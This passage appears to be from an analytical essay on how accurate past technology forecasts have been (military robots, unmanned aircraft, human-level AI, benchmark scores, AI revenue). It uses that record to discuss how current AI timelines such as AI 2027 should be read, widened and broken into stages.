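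The same reference class would have led to a forecast that Future Combat Systems, which the Army launched in 2003, would enter service around 2023 instead of within twelve years. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, argued that planners should have predicted in the 1990s that its technology was decades away. Kott recommended using trends to make such predictions and had found one that runs from bowmen to tanks. The energy that a weapon can direct at a target each second, relative to the weight of the whole system, doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and has doubled about every 15 years since.

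That trend would not have helped the Army, because Future Combat Systems had problems with armour and software, not firepower. The government auditor Paul Francis's comparison with the development of a new tank was more useful. He made it while the programme was still running, which is much harder than explaining a failure ten years after the cancellation.

The two-decade figure describes only programmes that finished. J-UCAS and Future Combat Systems were both cancelled, so a forecaster should have added a substantial chance that a programme would never finish. Two decades is also far too long for simple machines. Ukraine went from improvised quadcopters in 2022 to planning to buy millions of attack drones in 2025. A planner in 2005 who knew the history of fighter programmes would still have had to guess that the next important weapon would come from outside them.

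Targets set by law are a much smaller class. The 2000 law set two for unmanned systems, and the armed forces missed both. Adding two other official goals, South Korea's goal of a robot in every home and the UN Secretary-General's goal of a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, makes four misses out of four. Forecasters who used this class would have correctly expected a miss, but four cases are weak evidence. If governments met half of all such targets, four misses in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. A fair list would also include President Kennedy's goal of landing a man on the Moon before 1970, which NASA met with an enormous budget.

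For human-level AI, one possible class is the long series of failed predictions since the 1950s. Laplace's rule, an old formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, turns this into a number. After $N$ years without success, the chance of success within the next $n$ years is

$$\frac{n}{N + n + 1}$$

By 2009, AI research had gone 53 years without reaching human level, counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. Given that record, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of reaching it by 2026 at 17/71, or 24%, about half of what Shane Legg's forecast implied. The rule uses no information about AI except the date when research began, so its estimate is a sensible starting point but should be adjusted for other evidence.

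Robin Hanson drew a stronger conclusion from the same history. Impressive demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950, and each time many people thought human-level AI was close. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson gave a median date of about 2150 and was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not come in the next thirty years. In 2019 he still thought the boom then under way looked no different from earlier ones, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. It turned out to be very different, at least in language and mathematics. Past failures are evidence that people are bad at recognising when AI is close, which doesn't imply that it is always far away.

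### Hanson's estimate from progress so far

Hanson's other method, extrapolating from AI researchers' views of how far their own fields had come in 20 years, was more original. If a field has covered a share $f$ of the distance in $T$ years and the pace stays constant, the time remaining is

$$T \times \frac{1 - f}{f}$$

A typical answer of 5% gives 380 years, and 10% gives 180. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson asked about each field as people had defined it 20 years earlier, because researchers looking back can always redefine a field to focus on the parts that went well.

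In 2013 Claire Cardie, a specialist in processing language by computer, estimated 20% progress in 20 years, which at that rate leaves 80 years to go. Language models passed five-minute Turing tests only 12 years later. In 2014 Aaron Dollar put progress in robotic grasping at less than 1%, which implies almost 2,000 more years. Robots still handle objects much less well than people do, but by 2025 one could fold unfamiliar laundry.

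The problem was the assumption of a constant pace, under which a field that had covered 5% of the distance would need another 380 years. If the distance covered had instead doubled every five years, the field would have needed 4.3 doublings, or about 22 years. The researchers' estimates of their past progress may well have been accurate, but the forecast also depended on the assumed pace.

Hanson's own data included a warning that progress might be speeding up. In AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, the last three people to comment on the pace of progress, in 2015 and 2016, all reported acceleration, unlike most of those before them. Three answers are very few, but in a larger 2016 survey, 67% of respondents also said that progress was accelerating.

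That larger survey also shows how unstable the method is. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied Hanson's formula to all the responses and got 2056. The formula gives 2162 when applied only to people who had spent at least 20 years in their fields. That later date looks worse so far, even though this group should have been better able to judge progress, having seen the whole period in question.

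### Does the ranking hold up?

The table sets the main forecasts side by side.

| Forecast | Method | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer as fast as the brain by 2015 (2005 roadmap) | Computing trend | 10 years | Ten years early |
| Home computer as fast as the brain before 2030 (Moravec, 1998) | Computing trend | About 30 years | Roughly on time |
| The brain's speed for $1,000 in 2019 (Kurzweil, 1999) | Computing trend | 20 years | Missed |
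| Household robot sales in 2005–08 (UNECE) | Market projection | 4 years | Sales were 71% of forecast |
| Technology for a robot supply carrier by 2009 (National Research Council, 2002) | Expert panel | 7 years | Two or three years late |
| Technology for a robot that fights beside crewed vehicles by 2015 (same panel) | Expert panel | 13 years | Missed |
| Robots doing many infantry missions by 2015 (Johnson, 2005) | One expert's judgement | 10 years | Missed |
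| Driverless cars on the road around 2018 (GM, 2008) | Company plan | 10 years | Half right at most |
| Universal household robot by 2020 (Moravec, 2003) | Comparison with animal brains | 17 years | Missed |
| Unmanned aircraft in nine missions by 2010–25 (2005 roadmap) | Official timetable | 5–20 years | Three in regular use, one of them late |
| A third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 (Congress, 2000) | Legal target | 10 years | Missed |
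| A third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015 (Congress, 2000) | Legal target | 15 years | Missed |
| AI that passes a Turing test by 2040 (AGI-09 survey, 2009) | Expert survey | 31 years | Passed short tests in 2025 |
| Human-level AI most likely in 2025 (Legg, 2009) | Computing trend and neuroscience | 16 years | Undecided |
| Human-level AI in 200–400 years (Hanson, 2012) | Experts' views of past progress | 200–400 years | Looks far too long |

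The numerical methods seem to win. Of the first four forecasts, three came true by their dates or came within 30% of the right number. None of the next five, which depended on judgement, arrived in full and on time. If method made no difference, the chance that all three successes would fall among the four numerical forecasts is

$$\binom{4}{3} \Big/ \binom{9}{3} = \frac{4}{84} \approx 0.05$$

This evidence weakens if a single forecast is scored differently. The supercomputer forecast came true ten years early, and scoring it as a miss, as the 30% rule requires, raises the probability to 17%. Counting the supply carrier as a hit, because its Afghan trial began right at the edge of its window, also gives 17%. Nine forecasts are too few to support a ranking that depends on such scoring choices.

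The main problem is that forecasters used different methods for different subjects, which a larger table would not fix. They used numerical trends for computer speed and sales, where they had figures, and judgement for robots that had to work in forests and kitchens. Computers may be easier to forecast by any method. Kahn and Wiener's list, which Albright reviewed, supports this because it was mostly informed judgement and still did well on computers. Kott and Perconti's forecasts also support it, as they were about what machines would be able to do rather than how fast or cheap they would be. The best-supported finding is that forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they were made, though even here Fye and colleagues had different forecasts at each horizon.

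The National Research Council's panel forecast military ground robots better than the experts quoted in newspapers did. The panel had broken each vehicle down into its component technologies and asked when each technology would be ready. This is some evidence that careful engineering analysis produces better forecasts than quotations given to reporters, but it is only one comparison.

Hindsight affects which forecasts get into the studies. Kott and Perconti searched the literature more than 15 years after the forecasts appeared, and one of their five sources was a novel by Ralph Peters, whose accuracy they called "uncanny". Thousands of novels describe future weapons, and people are more likely to remember the ones that came close. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) makes the same point about science fiction in general, noting that many more of its inventions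 have failed to appear than have appeared. The average might be lower without the 12 statements from the novel, but Kott and Perconti did not publish separate scores for their sources.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* is sceptical of all these comparisons. None of the studies assigned forecasters to methods at random, so nobody can say that a method caused the better results. Mullins's 2012 study found that six of eight methods beat random guessing, but Open Philanthropy was not convinced by Fye and colleagues' definition of a random guess. It also warned against drawing major conclusions from the 2018 follow-up, which it had funded.

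A fair test would have many people answer the same questions by different methods, with someone committed in advance to checking the answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments come closest to this. In one of them, ordinary participants did about as well as chance on questions a year away, while a group with outstanding earlier records did substantially better. Those questions were mostly about world politics over periods of months. Nobody ran such a tournament on military robots or AI in 2000, which would have been early enough to have results by now.

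## How should this record change the way current AI forecasts are read?

Since 2018, forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and overestimated how quickly robots and other physical technology would advance. Many older forecasts erred in the same way, so it makes sense to judge forecasts of what AI will be able to do separately from forecasts of how many people will use it. Forecasters disagree about whether AI will now speed up the engineering, testing and purchasing that caused the old delays.

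### Test scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month forecasting tournament, a kind nobody had run in 2000. In it, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have known answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

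AI did better than expected on all four AI tests among those 38. The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. Their median dates were 2035 and 2030 respectively, which give delay ratios of about 0.2 and 0.4. Both are wide misses under the 30% rule.

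The other three tests covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading long passages. Averaged over all four, the superforecasters gave a probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the AI experts gave 24.6%. The same advances in language models raised all the scores, so these were not four independent mistakes. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate.

The institute's later panel also expected AI to progress more slowly in mathematics than it did. In August and September 2025, the institute asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median answer was 60%, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). About a year later, OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, which Scientific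 American described as only the second solution ever to one of the seven prize problems.

The experts' median forecast for 2030 was 20%, according to Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. If the chance were the same every year, that would imply about 4% for the first year.

The first of the panel's questions to resolve will tend to make its forecasts look too late, because a forecast for 2040 can't be shown to be too early until that year has passed. Questions about a fixed date avoid this problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which 421 people forecast the best scores at the end of 2025.

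| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Computer security contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

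Two medians were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. This is a good result, although a new OpenAI model raised the mathematics score to 24% while people were still answering. The respondents were also unusually optimistic about how fast AI would progress. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

Respondents who expected human-level AI sooner forecast the 2025 test scores about as well as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy also had no clear relation to people's estimates of long-term risks. A good record of forecasting test scores a year ahead is therefore little help in deciding whose date for human-level AI to trust.

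Another fixed-date forecast looked too low within weeks. METR, which evaluates AI, tracks the longest software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by the hours they take a skilled person. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how high this figure would be at the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

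### Robots, money and public attention

The participants in the 2022 tournament were too pessimistic about software and, in the same few months, far too optimistic about industrial climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million, respectively.

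Individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but even it did not clearly beat the rule. Part of the reason is that many questions were about things that change slowly.

The best record of dated predictions about robots and cars is the one Rodney Brooks began in 2018. He mostly predicted that something would not happen before a given year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) reviewed them in the middle of the year and found that nearly all those that had come due were correct or too optimistic. He predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028, and he knows of none that can reliably do even one. He also predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, and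 in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%.

A "no earlier than" prediction is easy to get right, since it comes true whether the machine arrives late or never. Brooks's record is good evidence that the companies' dates were too early, but weaker evidence that he knew the right ones. When he named a latest date, he was sometimes too hopeful himself. He expected some city to reserve a district for driverless cars by 2031, and now thinks that prediction is "in grave danger".

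Brooks also judges his own predictions. He wrote that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo already picks up and drops off passengers at most places within its service areas, yet he still lists the prediction as open. He argues that companies had promised cars that needed no remote staff, so his prediction was not about a service that relies on them. His argument is reasonable, but a forecaster who can always fall back on what companies originally promised will rarely have to mark a prediction wrong.

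AI companies' revenue grew much faster than even enthusiasts expected. In the 421-person survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given people an outdated starting figure, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

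The same people overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Revenue is a poor measure of AI's effect on the rest of the economy, and forecasts of better measures cannot be checked yet. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study expected that in 2030 AI would assist with 18% of American work hours, up from about 4% in late 2024, and driverless cars would provide 20% of ride-hailing trips.

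### How AI 2027 is doing

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed recent forecast. It describes month by month how AI might automate coding and then reach superintelligence within 2027. The AI Futures Project, which produced the forecast, has graded it twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable items was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the figure at 70–90%.

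The delay ratio is roughly the inverse of the pace, so these figures correspond to 1.5 and then 1.1 to 1.4. That would be a good result by the standards of the 2000s, if it lasts. But the result depends on how the graders combine the predictions. In the first grading, averaging by category gave a pace of 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75–84%. The second figure was higher because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

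Test scores were lower than forecast in this case. By mid-2025, the best model solved 74.5% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, below the scenario's 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The clearest misses for 2026 were about institutions. In the scenario, China's government combines the country's AI companies into one national effort, and the leading American company becomes secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, but neither seems to have happened.

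Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted human-level AI by 2027, has a similar record so far. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would become less important.

Forecasts about the AI industry as a whole have come fully true about half the time, even when they looked only a year ahead. The State of AI Report, an annual review, graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

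### Splitting a forecast into stages

If a company announces that armies will rely on self-driving supply trucks by 2030, it is making four claims, each with its own reference class.

| Stage | What would have to happen | Past cases to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Technical ability | A truck crosses unfamiliar country without help | DARPA's desert races; recent AI tests, where results often came early |
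| Reliability | Trucks do this for months with few failures | Driverless taxis, which the public could use 13 years after DARPA's city race |
| Fielding | Ordinary units use the trucks regularly | American weapons programmes, which often took two decades or ended in cancellation; Ukraine's robots, which took a few years |
| Wide use | Most supply units have them | Military drones, which became common in reconnaissance but rare in air combat |

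Now put a number on each. These are invented for illustration. Say there is an 80% chance that the ability exists by 2030, a 50% chance that some army has fielded the trucks by then if the ability exists, and a 40% chance that they are in wide use if an army has fielded them. The chance of the whole chain is

$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.16$$

The 50% takes into account whether the trucks become reliable enough. It could combine a 62.5% chance that they do with an 80% chance that an army then fields them.

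The company's announcement sounds likely because the first number is high, but the claim that matters to a supply officer has only a 16% chance of being true. Most recent good news about AI concerns the first stage, what a machine can do, and so does Shane Legg's estimate of a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028.

It is easy to get the 50% wrong, because it depends on when the ability arrives. Suppose that there is a 50% chance of the ability by the end of 2027 and a further 30% chance of it between 2028 and 2030. An early arrival leaves the army at least three years to buy trucks, so let the chance of fielding by 2030 be 70% in that case and one in six otherwise. The average is

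$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{6}}{0.8} = 0.5$$

Readers can also use these figures to update a forecast after a successful demonstration. If a truck crosses unfamiliar country in 2027, the ability is certain and the chance of fielding rises to 70%. The chance of wide use by 2030 rises only from 16% to about 28%, or a little more if an early start gives the trucks more time to spread.

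Splitting a forecast into stages can make it too pessimistic. If each of ten stages has an 80% chance, the whole chain has only an 11% chance, and a sceptic can always think of another stage. The stages may also happen out of order, so someone who treated self-driving as a necessary step would have badly underestimated Ukraine's remote-controlled ground robots. Three or four stages are usually enough, and forecasters can check whether each one could be bypassed.

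### Widening the range

Past delay ratios give a rough idea of how wide a forecast's range should be. The experts' forecast for the mathematics olympiad had a ratio of about 0.4, and Ray Kurzweil's translating telephone had one of 2.6. For a forecast made at the end of 2026 for the end of 2030, those ratios give a range from mid-2028 to 2037. The early end is more relevant to test scores and the late end to products. The actual date could fall outside this range on either side, because some forecasts from the 2000s still haven't come true.

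A single expert's range needs widening for another reason. Murphy and colleagues found that people's uncertainty about their own answers explained 49% of the variation in the panel's forecasts. Disagreement between people explained the other 51%. If variation here means variance, the spread of the whole panel is

$$\sqrt{1/0.49} \approx 1.4$$

times as wide as a typical expert's own. A ten-year range from one expert should therefore become about fourteen years, unless there is a good reason to prefer that expert to the rest.

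Experts also change their minds quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for human-level AI in large surveys of researchers moved from 2061 to 2047 in the 2023 survey. It leaves open whether researchers were responding to real progress or following the old habit of putting AI 15 to 25 years away. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026), forecasters moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. If informed people can move in both directions within two years, a forecast precise to the year deserves little trust.

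Some forecasters already allow for this. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a model with a median date of December 2028 for a superhuman AI programmer. He forecast 2030 instead, to allow for mistakes he could not identify, and now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. One of his colleagues recently lowered their new model's estimate of the chance of reaching a similar milestone by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly for the same reason.

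A forecast can give a wide range of dates and still be too late. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters estimated when a system could pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests. Their median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's longer AI forecasts with the institute. That range leaves only a 5% chance of success before 2035, which looks too low after the results of 2025 and 2026. The AI experts' range began in 2029, but only nine of them answered.

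### Checking for omissions

Widening a forecast's range does not help with a development that the forecast leaves out. Brooks's 2018 table on robotics and AI has rows for a robot as faithful as a dog and a conversational agent that remembers context, but none for a language model that writes software or proves theorems. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) has a section on what he missed eight years earlier.

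Readers can look for gaps in a forecast before the outcome is known by comparing it with lists of important developments drawn up independently by people in different fields. They can also ask what cheaper machine could do the same job less well but adequately. If the Pentagon's planners had asked this about stealthy combat jets in 2005, they might have thought of small attack drones.

It also helps to check what a forecast deliberately leaves out. The *AI 2027* team now states that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it down. These dates are conditional, like those in the old roadmaps, which assumed funding. To estimate what will actually happen, a reader has to account for the chance of regulation, war or a shortage of money.

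### Will the old delays last?

Brooks thinks outside events usually delay new technology. In January 2026, for example, Blue Origin paused its tourist flights to the edge of space for two years to work on a Moon landing, and in May one of its larger rockets exploded on the launch pad. Neither event had anything to do with whether the tourist rocket worked. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) lists more familiar obstacles to humanoid robots: cost, complexity, energy use, safety and a lack of good training data.

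Others think the old record is a poor guide because AI can do much of the work that used to take so long. Their best evidence comes from software. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the length of software tasks that models could complete with 50% reliability doubled about every three and a half months in 2025, or roughly an elevenfold increase in a year. Several later models also exceeded the author's expectations.

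How much this speeds up a whole project depends on how much of the project is software. If coding takes up a share $c$ of the time and AI makes it $k$ times as fast, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/k}$$

If a 20-year weapons programme spends a fifth of its time waiting for code, making coding four times as fast with AI would cut the programme to 17 years, and instant coding would cut it to 16. If AI made coding four times as fast and also halved the time needed for design, testing and purchasing, the total would fall to nine years. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much AI can shorten the other four-fifths. AI can help to design a part or draft a contract, but it is much less clear how it would shorten a flight-test season or speed up a vote in Congress.

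Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding vary widely. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated an average speedup of 4 times, up from 1.25 seven months before. A METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought these figures were too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff may have overestimated, since they build the product they were rating.

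This disagreement has a large effect on forecasts. The *AI 2027* team wants to date the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Its simple model assumes that the extra speed, $u - 1$, doubles every $T$ months, and that the milestone comes when AI makes coding 20 times as fast. The waiting time in months is

$$T \log_2 \frac{20 - 1}{u - 1}$$

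Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, uses a present speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which puts the date 21 months after mid-2026, in spring 2028. Anthropic's speed-up figure of 4 would move the date to summer 2027, and METR's lowest figure would move it to early 2030. All three dates assume that the doubling time stays at five months, but one of the team's forecasters warned that it could lengthen if the models' judgement and trustworthiness improve more slowly than their technical skill.

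Driverless taxis show that physical services can spread faster than a sceptic expects. Brooks counted five major American cities with Waymo's service in 2025 and expected ten in 2026, so he thought reaching 50 of the country's 100 largest cities before 2028 would require an impossible fivefold increase in 2027. By October 2026 Waymo was already in 15 cities, though perhaps not all of them are among the 100 largest. It would now need a little over a threefold increase, which is still unlikely but much more plausible than Brooks suggested. Waymo's growth is weak evidence that AI itself shortens delays, however, because it follows 17 years of work, most of it done before AI could do much engineering.

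For now, the old delays look like a poor guide to software people can use over the Internet, but a reasonable starting point for machines that need factories, safety tests or government buyers. The best way to settle the dispute is to measure the time from a first successful demonstration to regular use. If that time is much shorter in several fields at once for projects begun after 2025 than for similar earlier ones, AI is probably removing the old obstacles. A new combat drone that entered service within five years of its first design, without wartime pressure, would be strong evidence. So would a randomised trial in which programmers worked four times as fast with AI.

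The opposite results would favour Brooks. For example, models might keep beating forecasts on tests while driverless cars stay well below 20% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, home robots remain demonstrations and the U.S. Air Force falls far short of its planned 150 unmanned fighters. High revenue for AI companies would be weak evidence either way, because software can sell quickly without speeding up the deployment of physical machines. War and heavy spending can also speed up deployment, as they did in Ukraine, so a fair comparison would include projects with similar funding and urgency that made little use of AI.
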